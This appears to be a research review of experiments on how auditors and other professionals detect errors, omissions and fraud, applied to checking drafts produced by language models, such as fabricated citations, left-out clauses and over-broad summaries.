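Gold and colleagues write that reviewers rarely find more than 50 percent of seeded errors, even in highly simplified experiments. They cite experiments by Asare and McDaniel, Bamber and Ramsay, and Tan and Trotman, but don't give a separate rate for each. Bamber and Ramsay describe the accuracy rates in *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review* (1997) as consistent with earlier research, which is some support for treating the experiments together.

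The summary is harder to reconcile with the experiment by Owhoso and colleagues. Gold and colleagues cite that experiment for a detection rate under 50 percent, and for a rate of 75 percent among industry specialists looking for errors common in their industry.

Both figures could be right. Owhoso and colleagues also had auditors review work outside their specialism, where they were not effective at finding errors. If specialists found 75 percent and the others 20 percent (an invented figure), the average would be 47.5 percent. The 75 percent might also describe a senior and a manager together, and two people can reach it even if each finds only half of the errors. "Rarely more than half" seems fair for a single reviewer on ordinary material, but possibly too low for a specialist on familiar material.

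Beginners can find far fewer errors. Carrasco's reviewers were 67 master's students who stood in for new staff auditors and had about seven weeks of audit experience on average. They found about one of the eight seeded errors each, even though any comment that asked for more work or more discussion of the problem counted as finding it. The students found about 10 percent of the mechanical errors and 17 percent of the conceptual ones, so they don't fit the pattern of juniors doing best on mechanical errors.

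That may only mean that Carrasco's mechanical errors were hard to see. A detection rate depends on which errors the researcher plants, and there is no standard set. It is also unclear whether the laboratory setting raises or lowers the rate. Participants can't phone the client or open last year's file, but they are probably more alert than usual, and their workpapers probably contain more errors than real ones do.

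### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each find half the errors in a document. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a given error is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so together they find 75 percent of the errors. If they miss exactly the same errors, together they still find only 50 percent.

Most pairs will fall in between, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose half the errors are easy and each reviewer finds 80 percent of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer finds only 20 percent. Each reviewer still finds half of all the errors. Together they find 96 percent of the easy errors but only 36 percent of the hard ones, or 66 percent overall. A third, similar reviewer would raise this to 74 percent, compared with 87.5 percent if the reviewers' misses were unrelated.

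Reviewers find more errors together when they are good at finding different kinds. Suppose half the errors are mechanical and half are conceptual, and a senior finds 70 percent of the mechanical errors and 30 percent of the conceptual ones, while a manager does the reverse.

| Pair of reviewers, each of whom finds half the errors | Errors found by at least one |
|---|---|
| Both miss the same errors | 50% |
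| Some errors are hard for both | 66% |
| Two seniors | 71% |
| Misses are unrelated | 75% |
| A senior and a manager | 79% |

These rates are invented, but the experiments support the same conclusion. When Harding and Trotman combined the results of people who had worked separately, a staff auditor and a senior found more errors than two seniors or two staff auditors. Bamber and Ramsay likewise found that the combined reviews of seniors and managers were more effective than those of either rank alone.

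These pairs, though, were what researchers call nominal teams. The members never work together, and the researcher adds up what each of them found. In a real team, the members review in turn, and the later reviewer knows that someone has already reviewed the file.

Owhoso and colleagues found that when teams worked within their specialism, nominal teams caught more mechanical errors than real teams, but not more conceptual errors. When they worked outside it, nominal teams caught more of both.

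A likely reason is that managers trust the senior to have checked the figures, though the comparison doesn't prove it. Managers may see conceptual errors as their own responsibility and look for them even when someone else has already read the file. If the manager in the example finds only 10 percent of the mechanical errors that the senior missed, instead of 30 percent, the pair finds 73 percent of all mechanical errors instead of 79 percent.

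A firm could protect against this by having the second person review the work before seeing the first person's comments. That takes more work, since both will spend time on the same errors, but it would be closer to a nominal team.

### Splitting the work between reviewers

If seniors are better at finding mechanical errors and managers at finding conceptual ones, it seems sensible to have each look only for that kind, as professional advice at the time recommended. Bamber and Ramsay tested this with 35 managers and 39 seniors, who reviewed a realistic set of workpapers. Half looked only for the kind of error assigned to their rank, and half looked for both kinds.

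The specialised reviewers were significantly less accurate. They also took longer on average, according to the later summary. That summary describes the same number of managers and seniors, so it is probably about the same experiment.

One explanation for this surprising result is that finding one kind of error can lead a reviewer to the other. A senior who finds that a figure doesn't match its source may ask why, and discover that the preparer tested the wrong account. If she has been told to leave the reasoning to someone else, she may correct the figure and move on. Another explanation is that the reviewers weren't used to specialised review, since surveys had found that reviewers commonly looked for every kind of error. They might get better at it with practice, which a single session can't show.

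The order of review may be easier to change. Ballou cites a 1996 study by Phillips in which reviewers were best at finding misstatements in doubtful areas of accounting when they examined high-risk accounts early. Phillips argued that they could then make better use of what they read later.

### Preparing similar work first

Carrasco was mainly interested in a change in how auditors learn. Large firms had begun sending basic tasks to service centres, often in other countries, so new auditors were reviewing kinds of work they had never done. The same could happen if a language model does the basic tasks.

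In the experiment, some students first prepared investment workpapers for one company, while others reviewed a finished, error-free set for the same company. Everyone then reviewed the canoe company's workpapers. Some worked alone, and others shared the room with someone playing an audit manager, who was busy with another task and would not review their work.

| What the student did first | Manager in the room | Mechanical errors found (of 5) | Conceptual errors found (of 3) |
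|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | No | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Reviewed | Yes | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Prepared | No | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Prepared | Yes | 1.14 | 0.50 |

Students who had prepared similar work found an average of 0.64 mechanical errors, compared with 0.35 for those who had not. But they had an advantage only when a manager was in the room. Among students who worked alone, those who had prepared similar work did slightly worse.

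Carrasco's explanation comes from research on how people behave in front of others. People associate a superior's presence with being judged, so they try harder, and the extra effort helps most on a task they already know. This fits Tan and Kao's experimental results on accountability and knowledge. But the group that did well had only 14 students, and even they found fewer than a quarter of the mechanical errors. One short task is also a poor substitute for the year or two that new auditors used to spend preparing workpapers.

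Preparing similar work made no detectable difference to conceptual errors. If practice does help with those, it probably takes much more of it.

### Writing review notes

Reviewers usually write notes telling the preparer what to fix. Ballou tested whether writing notes helps reviewers notice a wrong conclusion. The reviewers, who specialised in financial services, read a workpaper in which the preparer had investigated an unexpected change in a client's figures and accepted the client's innocent explanation. A reviewer might approve such an explanation when the real cause is an error or fraud.

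Ballou found that reviewers who had to write notes were at greater risk of accepting a wrong explanation than reviewers who did not. Writing might have been expected to lower the risk, because people who write down arguments against a claim tend to believe it less. A decision aid with general guidance on how to evaluate this kind of test did lower it. When reviewers had the aid and also had to write notes, the two effects offset each other.

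Ballou attributes these results to limited attention. A reviewer who has to write up every unclear heading and missing reference has less attention left to ask what else could have caused the change. The aid may have freed some of that attention by organising the job. The effects were stronger among reviewers who were already more likely to accept a wrong explanation. These reviewers were more concerned about the cost of extra work and about matters such as documentation.

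This seems to conflict with the experiment in which Glover, Prawitt and Wilks had auditors list a weakness of a test before doing it, which made them less easily reassured by the result. The results may differ because of what people wrote about. Those auditors had to answer one question, about the quality of the evidence, whereas Ballou's reviewers could fill a page with notes without ever questioning the client's explanation.

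A tax adviser might leave twenty comments on the tone, length and headings of a memo drafted by a language model, and feel that she has reviewed it thoroughly. It would be safer to write down other possible answers to the tax question before editing the memo, though nobody in these experiments tested that order.

### Confidence and speaking up

A reviewer who knew which parts she was unsure about could ask a colleague to check them. *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (Harding, Hughes and Trotman, 2005) tested whether reviewers' confidence matched their accuracy and found them overconfident. A reviewer who is 90 percent sure of each of 20 judgments, for example, is overconfident if she gets 14 right instead of about 18. Seniors were no better calibrated than staff auditors, and neither group was better calibrated on one kind of error than on the other.

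Faulty memory adds to the problem. Ballou cites a 1989 study in which Moeckel and Plumlee found that auditors were often as confident about things they misremembered from a workpaper as about things they remembered correctly. In a separate study, Moeckel found that experienced auditors sometimes altered their memory of what they had read to fit what they already knew, while less experienced ones failed to connect pieces of evidence they had read separately. Either mistake could cause a reviewer to miss a conceptual error when the evidence against a conclusion is several pages away from it.

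Reviewers may also underestimate how far a document has been written to please them. *A field-based analysis of audit workpaper review* (2005) reports strong evidence that auditors tailor their work to suit their superiors, but finds that they are less aware of their subordinates doing the same. Users often tell a language model what kind of memo they want, so a draft that suits their taste is not evidence of careful work.

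Finding an error also does little good if the finder doesn't report it. Gold and colleagues asked more than 190 auditors what they would do if they found a probable material misstatement in workpapers that had already passed review. Auditors were more willing to report it in an office that treated mistakes as something to learn from than in one that blamed people for them, and more willing to report their own mistakes than a colleague's. Both differences appeared for mechanical errors but not for conceptual ones.

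The reluctance to report a colleague's mistake appeared only in the office with a culture of blame. An auditor who finds a language model's mistake during her own review has no colleague to protect. If she finds it after the draft is approved, reporting it exposes whoever approved it, so the same reluctance could return.

### Fabricated citations and unsupported inferences

A fabricated citation is closest to a mechanical error, because checking whether a court decided a case of that name in that year takes little judgment. A reviewer can often catch an ordinary mechanical error by comparing two numbers in the file. But an invented case can agree with everything else in the draft, so she has to look it up elsewhere, much as Carrasco's students might have had to look up which shares were in the S&P 500. Detection rates for errors visible within the file may therefore overstate how often reviewers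 catch fabricated citations when they don't open the sources.

An unsupported inference is a conceptual error. Suppose a draft accurately quotes a real decision that allowed a deduction to someone who ran her whole business from home, and concludes that a client who works at home on Fridays can take it too. To find the error, the reviewer has to notice that the client's facts are too different for the decision to support that conclusion.

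ICAEW, a British body for accountants, found an error of this kind when it tested several language models on audit work in 2025. One model, Claude, rated the audit as low risk, partly because the auditor had worked with the client for a long time. It did not identify a new finance director and high turnover among the finance staff as possible signs of weaker controls. A reviewer looking for wrong numbers would not have found this mistake, though newer models may well avoid it.

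Some errors in a legal draft are harder to find than others. If the draft cites a real case but reports the opposite result, anyone who opens the decision can see the mistake. If it reports the result correctly but omits a condition the court attached, a junior lawyer may read the decision and still approve the draft. If it leaves out a relevant case altogether, the reviewer has nothing on the page to check.

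Bamber and Ramsay's results are a reason not to have a junior check only the citations and a partner read only the argument. If both read the whole draft separately, the firm would still use their different strengths without telling either of them what to ignore.

These experiments predict that one professional reviewing a language model's draft will often miss half or more of its errors, and that junior reviewers will be relatively better at catching fabricated citations and experienced ones at catching unsupported inferences. They also predict that a second reviewer of a different rank will catch many of the remaining errors, but fewer if that person assumes someone else has already checked the facts.

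## Do reviewers notice what has been left out?

In the experiments on reviewing workpapers, most of the planted mistakes were on the page. *Do Client-Prepared Internal Control Documentation and Business Process Flowcharts Help or Hinder* (Bierstaker, Hunton and Thibodeau, 2009) tested omissions instead, by asking 395 experienced auditors to identify the internal controls missing from a business process. For example, a company might pay its suppliers without anyone checking that the goods arrived.

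Each auditor had a control matrix, a table for listing the controls over a process. Some auditors got a blank matrix, and others got one the client had filled in. Some in each group also had a flowchart of the process. Auditors with both a blank matrix and a flowchart found significantly more missing controls than the other three groups, which did not differ from one another.

The auditors probably needed both a reason to think for themselves and a description of the process to think about. A flowchart might show an invoice going straight from the purchasing desk to the payments desk, and a blank matrix makes the auditor decide what control belongs between them. An auditor given a matrix the client has already filled in can check every control listed without asking what else should be there. If she has a blank matrix but no flowchart, she has to reconstruct the process from memory.

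Bierstaker and colleagues recommend that auditors use a flowchart to finish their own evaluation before reading the client's version. This recommendation goes slightly beyond their experiment, which compared auditors who had one kind of matrix with auditors who had the other.

### Doubts about the data

A more serious problem is that Bentley University concluded in 2014 that Hunton had fabricated data in two other papers, as Retraction Watch's *Accounting professor notches 30 (!) retractions after misconduct finding* (2015) reports. The American Accounting Association then retracted 25 more because his co-authors could not supply the data or confirm that the studies took place as described. The association found no evidence that the co-authors knew of the misconduct. In a later article, Retraction Watch counted 37 retractions and quoted the university's report, which called all of Hunton's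 research at Bentley suspect.

Thibodeau still listed the 2009 experiment among his publications in a CV from 2023 or later, but that doesn't establish who collected the data or whether they are sound. It is safer to treat the result as a plausible idea that needs support from elsewhere. (Hunton also worked with Gomaa and Rose on the experiment in which the threat of a lawsuit made auditors rely more on an aid. That result needs the same caution, although the larger experiment with 235 auditors pointed the same way.)

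*Auditors' memory of internal control information* (Kopp and Bierstaker, 2006), which Hunton did not co-author, offers some support. It compared audit seniors who completed a questionnaire about a company's controls with seniors who reviewed one someone else had completed. Those who completed it remembered significantly more of both the strengths and the weaknesses. They also rated the risk at about the same level as managers in their firm. Remembering controls is different from noticing that one is missing, but an auditor who remembers more of a system can compare more of it with what she would expect.

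The reviewer need not write the questionnaire herself, since a standard one helped the auditors in Bierstaker and Thibodeau's *The effect of format and experience on internal control evaluation* (2006). An auditor can use a standard questionnaire to find missing controls because it covers those that ought to exist, whereas a client's completed matrix lists only the ones that do.

### A car that won't start

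Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed in 1978 that people easily overlook what is missing from a list. They used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches, to show why a car might not start. It had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". People estimated how often each branch would be the cause.

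Some participants saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. A car can still fail for those reasons, so they should have counted them under "all other problems". The estimates from people who saw the full tree show roughly how much they should have added to that category.

| Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share implied by the full tree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 7.8% |
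| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |

People adjusted for the missing branches, but by far too little. Experienced car mechanics were also insensitive to the omissions, even though they knew that cars have ignition systems. In another version, when the researchers split one branch into two, people thought its causes were more common. Similarly, a summary with three paragraphs on payment terms could make those terms seem more important.

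There are possible explanations other than forgetting. Hirt and Castellan argued in 1988 that people may put a missing cause into one of the remaining branches, for example by counting an ignition fault as a battery problem. People may also assume that whoever drew the tree included all the main causes. That is a fair assumption about a diagram from a competent engineer, but a reviewer who assumes a language model's summary includes all the main points is taking for granted what she is supposed to check.

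Psychologists call this insensitivity to missing information "omission neglect." Missing items don't attract attention, and the items that are present can make it harder to think of others. People also tend to start from what they have read and adjust too little for what they haven't. Judging one thing at a time makes this worse because there is nothing to compare it with. A reader with two summaries of the same contract, for example, may notice that only one mentions a penalty.

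### Expectation, comparison and gap

To catch an omission, a reviewer has to work out what the document should contain, compare that with what it does contain, and recognise that something important is missing. She can skip the first step when checking for a fabricated citation, because the citation is in the draft for her to look up.

Suppose, using invented rates, that a reviewer thinks of 60 percent of the items missing from a draft, looks for 80 percent of those, and recognises the problem in 90 percent of the cases where she looks. She will catch 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 43 percent, of the omissions. If her firm makes her compare everything she expected with the draft, the figure rises to 54 percent. However carefully she compares, she can't catch more than 60 percent, because she never thought of the rest. Whatever the true rates are, the share of missing items she thinks of limits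 the share she can catch.

A vague sense that something is missing doesn't help much either. The people whose aid lacked a variable noticed that its advice was biased but couldn't correct for it.

### Tax preparers with missing facts

A fact can be missing from the client's file as well as from the draft. *Examination of the Effects of Experience and Missing Information* (Lewis, 1996), a dissertation on tax preparers, gives the example of Tom, who wants to deduct a loss from renting out his vacation home. He can't do so if his personal use of the home exceeds 14 days or 10 percent of the days he rents it out, whichever is greater. Tom rented it out for 100 days, so the limit is 14. He spent eight days there with his wife and child, so the loss looks deductible.

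But his parents also stayed for seven days and his brother for four, and the rule counts their days as his. The total is 19, so he can't deduct the loss. Nothing in Tom's account is false or looks incomplete. If his adviser gave that account to a language model, its memo could match her notes perfectly and still be wrong. She would catch the mistake only if she knew to ask who else had stayed there.

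Lewis found that experienced preparers were better than novices at recognising which facts were relevant to a tax question. In the main test, some preparers lacked relevant information, and Lewis told only some of them that it was missing. This prompt changed how strongly the less experienced preparers made their recommendations, but it made no significant difference to those with more experience of the specific issue.

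Lewis concludes that the experienced preparers had already noticed the gap. That may be right, but the result would look the same if they had ignored the prompt. Lewis also expected preparers who knew that something was missing to make weaker recommendations than those who had all the facts, but found no significant difference. If people don't become more cautious when they learn of a gap, the strength of their recommendations is a poor sign of whether they noticed it.

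The effect on less experienced preparers is easier to interpret. The prompt changed their recommendations, so they almost certainly hadn't already taken the missing information into account. A junior who checks a model's memo may therefore need someone to tell her that a fact is missing, and preferably which one.

Knowledge also matters in searching for missing authorities, because an adviser who can't name the legal issue is unlikely to find a decision that the draft left out. In a 1995 study that Lewis describes, Spilker asked people to pick search terms for a tax question. Those with both training and practical experience chose more relevant terms than novices did. Time pressure improved the experts' choices but made the novices' worse. In a later experiment by Ewing and Spilker, however, time pressure also made tax professionals' searches more one-sided.

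### Omissions look innocent

People may also take an omission less seriously once they have found it. *Error or Fraud* (Hamilton and Smith, 2020) reports experiments with 58 corporate managers and 215 auditors. The managers chose to leave a transaction out of the accounts rather than record it wrongly, and to leave critical information out of supporting documents rather than include something misleading. According to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*, the managers believed an omission would look less deliberate.

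The auditors generally thought that misstatements caused by omission were unintentional. They were less sceptical of a missing transaction than of one recorded wrongly, and less sceptical when a document left something out than when it misrepresented something.

The auditors' reaction is understandable, because people often forget things and most omissions in a company's records may well be honest. But a dishonest manager who knows this has good reason to hide a debt by never recording it.

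These auditors were evaluating misstatements that somebody had already identified, so the experiments don't measure how often auditors find omissions. A language model's draft is also different because an omission can do as much harm whether or not anyone intended it. The milder reaction to omissions may still carry over. A reviewer who finds an invented case in a draft will probably distrust the rest of it. If she finds that the draft left out a real case, she may just add it and move on, although a model that missed one contrary decision could easily have missed others.

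The managers' preference also affects the documents that a firm gives a model. If a client removes a side agreement from a contract file, even a perfect summary will leave out the agreement.

### Things in plain sight

People can even miss something in plain view because their attention is on something else, which is called inattentional blindness. In a 1999 demonstration by Simons and Chabris, about half of the viewers counting basketball passes in a video failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game.

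In *The Invisible Fraud*, Edmonds, Sorensen and Stallings (2021) looked for the same effect in senior audit associates by placing visual signs of fraud in the evidence the associates were testing. For example, invoices from different suppliers might all use the same unusual layout. An auditor matching the invoice amounts to the accounts may look straight at the invoices and not notice the shared layout.

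The associates did show inattentional blindness. Edmonds and colleagues tried to reduce it with priming, which brings an idea to mind before the task, and with strategic reasoning, which involves thinking about how the other side might act. They report that priming significantly reduced the blindness, and they consider it cheap enough for firms to use.

The fraud signs were on the page, so this experiment is only indirect evidence about omissions. Some omissions leave visible traces, as when a summary skips from clause 13 to clause 15, or mentions "the exceptions below" and then lists none. A reviewer checking figures could overlook those traces as easily as the associates overlooked signs of fraud, and a reminder to look for them might help. But many omissions leave no trace, and priming could help with those only by bringing the missing subject to mind.

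### How often models leave things out

Doctors use language models to turn recorded consultations into notes. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari and colleagues, 2025), clinicians compared such notes with the transcripts, sentence by sentence.

| | Unsupported content in the notes | Omissions from the notes |
|---|---|---|
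| Sentences examined | 12,999 (notes) | 49,590 (transcripts) |
| Sentences with the error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Errors the clinicians judged major | 84 | 286 |

There were about nine omissions for every unsupported sentence. Unsupported sentences were more likely to be major (44 percent, against 17 percent of omissions), but major omissions still outnumbered major unsupported sentences by more than three to one. The percentages in the second row have different denominators, so the counts are a better comparison.

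The clinicians may also have missed some omissions, since they faced the same difficulty as any other reviewer. But they had the transcript beside them and had to consider every sentence in it, which few busy professionals do.

A summary can also leave out a few words that limit a claim. For example, "the drug reduced pain in adults under 60 over six weeks" might become "the drug reduces pain". *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most models stated findings more broadly than the research did, even when prompted for accuracy. Three models did so in 26 to 73 percent of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times higher for the models' summaries than for summaries written by people.

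This kind of omission falls between the two sides of the comparison. The model has invented nothing, but by dropping the limit it turns a true statement into one the source doesn't support. A reviewer can catch this by comparing the sentence with its source, so it is easier to find than a missing topic.

Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, so current rates may be lower. Neither study covered contracts or tax memos. A contract has fewer irrelevant sentences than a conversation with a doctor, but a single missing clause can change its value.

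### A contract without its termination clause

Suppose an auditor wants to know how much future revenue a client can count on from its largest customer. A language model summarises the 30-page contract between them. The summary correctly lists the five-year term, the customer's payments of $500,000 a month, due within 30 days of each invoice, and the client's obligation to deliver weekly. But it leaves out clause 14, which lets the customer end the contract at any time on 90 days' notice.

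If the auditor starts with the summary, she will probably check each statement against the contract and find no mistakes. She may feel she has reviewed it properly, much as the Dutch auditors were reassured by a complete disclosure checklist. Five years at $500,000 a month comes to $30 million, but the customer is committed to only about three months, or $1.5 million. She might see clause 14 while looking up something else, but the summary gives her no reason to look for it.

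Now suppose she spends five minutes writing down what she needs to know before she opens the summary.

| Question on her list | Answer in the summary | Answer in the contract |
|---|---|---|
| How long does it last? | Five years | Five years |
| What does the customer pay? | $500,000 a month | $500,000 a month |
| Who can end it early? | None | The customer, on 90 days' notice |
| What happens if the client is sold? | None | None |

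The list gives her two blanks to investigate. One leads her to clause 14. The other is a question the contract doesn't answer either, so the summary left nothing out there, though she may still want to raise the question with the client.

The timing matters because a list written after reading the summary would probably follow its headings, just as people who saw the shorter fault tree thought mainly about the branches it showed. Her experience matters too, because a new auditor might not know that customers can sometimes leave a five-year contract early, and her list would then have the same gap as the summary.

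Even an expert's list will miss unusual clauses, such as one requiring the client to refund part of the price if it ever sells to another customer for less. The auditor could therefore also go through the contract's headings and mark each one that the summary doesn't cover. The headings would serve much the same purpose as the flowchart in the experiment by Bierstaker and colleagues, and her list would serve as the blank matrix. That experiment is too doubtful to prove that this combination works, and it didn't involve summaries, but the fault trees give an independent reason to expect some benefit.

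This evidence predicts that professionals will miss a larger share of a language model's omissions than of its fabrications, especially if they are inexperienced or start by reading the draft. It also predicts, less firmly, that they will catch more omissions if they first list what the draft should contain and then check both the list and the draft against the source.

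## How does a language model's draft differ from the aids that were tested?

A bond-rating formula applies a fixed rule and gives an auditor one answer to a question she has often already considered. A language model's memo gives her dozens of claims in polished prose, and it may be the first thing she reads on the subject. Some of the differences between the two make her more likely to accept a mistake than the participants in the earlier experiments were, while others make mistakes easier to catch.

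### Many claims in fluent prose

An adviser who can't check every statement in a memo has to choose which ones to check, and their wording will probably influence her choice.

People tend to believe statements that are easy to read, and a language model can write a false paragraph as smoothly as a true one. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that polished writing used to be a rough sign of competence, because good prose took education and editing.

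In the study, 81 people without expert knowledge rated short texts about silk, matcha and quantum computing from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). The fabricated texts included an invented Chinese dynasty and an invented molecule and matched the true ones in length and tone.

| What readers saw with the text | Rating of fabricated text | Rating of true text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.28 | 5.78 |
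| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 |
| Count of verified claims | 3.93 | 8.08 |

Without any label, readers showed no detectable ability to tell true text from fabrications. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because all the unlabelled true text was about quantum computing, while the unlabelled fabrications covered other topics. Readers may have found quantum computing harder to believe, which could have hidden an ability to spot fabrications.

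The count of verified claims was also always correct, because the researchers set it. When they tested an automatic version of the score on 200 model answers, it got 0.535, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A firm that buys such a display shouldn't expect the results in the table.

Length can also mislead readers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), longer explanations made people more confident that a model's answer was right, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the same scale, people scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and the model's stated confidence.

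Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates answers to hard science and mathematics problems, half of them wrong. An explanation arguing for the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 61 to 75 percent. The accuracy figures imply that acceptance of wrong answers also rose, from about 53 to 58 percent. When shown arguments both for and against the answer, people accepted 68 percent of the right answers and about 47 percent of the wrong ones. Each group had only 25 people, so the differences for wrong answers could be due to chance.

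Fluent prose therefore pushes towards over-reliance, at least for claims that readers don't check.

### Claims that can be looked up

Fabricated citations in a language model's draft should be easier to catch than a formula's wrong forecasts. A tax adviser can look up a citation in a few minutes and find that the case doesn't exist, even if she doesn't think her judgment is better than the model's. An auditor who predicts that a company will fail can't yet check whether she is right, so she can only choose between her own judgment and the aid's.

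But she has to open the database first. Palod and colleagues deliberately chose problems that their participants couldn't verify, and Steyvers and colleagues told people in their short-answer experiments not to look anything up. Both therefore measured what readers believe before checking. Those beliefs still matter because a busy reader probably won't check claims that already seem true.

Other parts of a memo are more like a forecast. The adviser can't use a database to check whether her client's facts are close enough to those in a decision, or whether the memo has left out the best argument against her. The older experiments apply better to these parts.

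### A draft in place of a first judgment

Many experimenters recorded a person's own answer before showing the aid's. But an adviser who starts with a model's memo may never form an answer of her own to prefer over the memo's. This weakens the prediction that confident professionals will reject sound conclusions, and strengthens the predictions that people will follow a wrong aid and overlook what it leaves out.

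In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people saw the model's answer before choosing their own. They chose the same answer 82 percent of the time, although the models were right in only about half the cases. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right in 39 percent of those cases. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so a tax professional should do better on tax.

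If a firm asks for a short written view before anyone opens the draft, the older findings on overconfidence should apply again.

### An error rate that moves

The students who predicted baseball awards knew that their rule was right about 75 percent of the time. A language model has no single accuracy rate like that. It may be reliable on a well-known statute and poor on an obscure ruling, and its developer may replace it next month. An adviser who checks fifty citations and finds them all genuine has learned how that model performed on those questions. If people treat a model as Briggs's participants treated an aid that had stopped being accurate, a good record will lead them to rely on it too much after conditions change.

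A model may also make the same mistakes as its readers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people who saw a model's answer without sources or an explanation agreed with 78.2 percent of wrong answers but only 67.2 percent of right ones. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of people could answer, and they warn that this choice probably explains the pattern. Still, the result suggests that an adviser's instinct offers little protection when the model repeats a common misconception.

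A language model that expressed its uncertainty accurately could, however, give an auditor some idea of which answers to doubt, which a formula's overall accuracy rate can't do. In the tests by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers fairly well, scoring about 0.75 to 0.78, while people reading the standard explanations scored about 0.6. Readers did better when the wording of the explanation matched the model's internal confidence.

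### A preparer without a reputation

A senior reviewing a workpaper can ask the junior who prepared it how he got a figure, and may remember that he was careless last month. The junior knows he could lose his job for signing off work he didn't do. A model can answer questions too, but the reviewer has to check those answers as well. Palod and colleagues point to evidence that even a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer.

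A language model's draft may also contain different kinds of mistakes from a person's. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) studied corrections to newspaper articles and found typical human slips, such as wrong units and wrongly converted Japanese characters, that existing tests of language models' errors don't focus on. Researchers who plant errors in workpapers often imitate human slips, such as a reversed debit and credit. A reviewer who has learned where juniors go wrong may therefore look in the wrong places in a model's draft.

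These differences push towards missing more errors, though the lack of a colleague to protect pushes slightly the other way.

### When errors are rare

Carrasco put eight errors into one set of workpapers. A memo from a good language model may contain one error or none, and people miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare.

The clearest evidence from professionals at work comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1 percent of cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the 50 cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed only 12 percent of the cancers.

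The laboratory also differed from the clinic in that the radiologists knew they were in a study. But they should have been at least as motivated in the clinic, where they thought the patients were real. Most of the missed cancers were visible enough to find. Of the 15 missed in the clinic, all six radiologists found the same seven in the laboratory, and at least one found each of the other eight.

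Other kinds of search give similar results. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage check in which the miss rate rose four-fold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50 percent to 1 percent. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Feedback after every case made the shift larger, probably because people kept hearing that they had been right to report nothing.

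Attention may matter as well. Dewis, Hout and colleagues attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering, based on an experiment with 60 people (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026). Both explanations could be right, since a person who expects to find nothing has little to keep her attention on the task.

These experiments used images rather than memos. When an adviser searches for an invented case and finds nothing, the result is much less ambiguous than a faint shadow on a mammogram, so the rarity of invented cases probably won't make her misread it. But after 39 genuine citations, she may not look up the fortieth. Deciding whether an inference is supported takes judgment, so the rarity of unsupported inferences could both shorten her search and make her more willing to accept a doubtful one.

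Clients can be better off with a model that makes fewer errors, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them. In a hypothetical example, an older model invents 50 of 1,000 citations and reviewers catch half, so 25 reach clients. A newer model invents 5 of 1,000 and reviewers catch only 30 percent, so 3 or 4 reach clients.

Adding reviewers may help less than expected if they all assume the draft is fine. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) uses data from students who looked for cancerous blood cells in images. When 10 percent of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1 percent of those images on average, and a majority vote among seven students appeared to do even worse. If each person is more likely to be wrong than right, a majority usually is too. A firm should therefore investigate an error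 that any one reviewer reports, without waiting for most of them to agree.

The effect is hard to reduce. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including slowing responses and adding a second searcher. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. Epping and colleagues tried a similar idea on a medical labelling platform, where 20 percent of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. People missed fewer of these images when half the practice images, rather than 20 percent, showed such cells. A firm could try the same by giving staff practice drafts with many false citations, though none of these experiments tested that.

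### Reluctance to raise an alarm

Auditors may also overlook problems because they have learned that raising them has bad consequences. In *Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives* (Hobson, Mayew and colleagues, 2017), 31 auditors averaging about 24 years' experience studied chief executives' answers to analysts' questions and judged whether each company's results were fraudulent. They knew that about half of the companies in the pool had later been linked to fraud or a related investigation or lawsuit. Some auditors also received a short instruction that people often feel uncomfortable when they lie.

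| Auditors | Correct on fraud companies | Correct on other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 43% | 83% |
| With the instruction | 70% | 72% |

Hobson and colleagues think auditors learn over the years to avoid false alarms. An auditor who suspects fraud creates extra work, strains the relationship with the client and may get a poor evaluation from her supervisor. In *Paper*, a University of Illinois News Bureau report on the study, Peecher says no auditor wants to be seen as crying wolf. The instruction made the warning signs harder to explain away.

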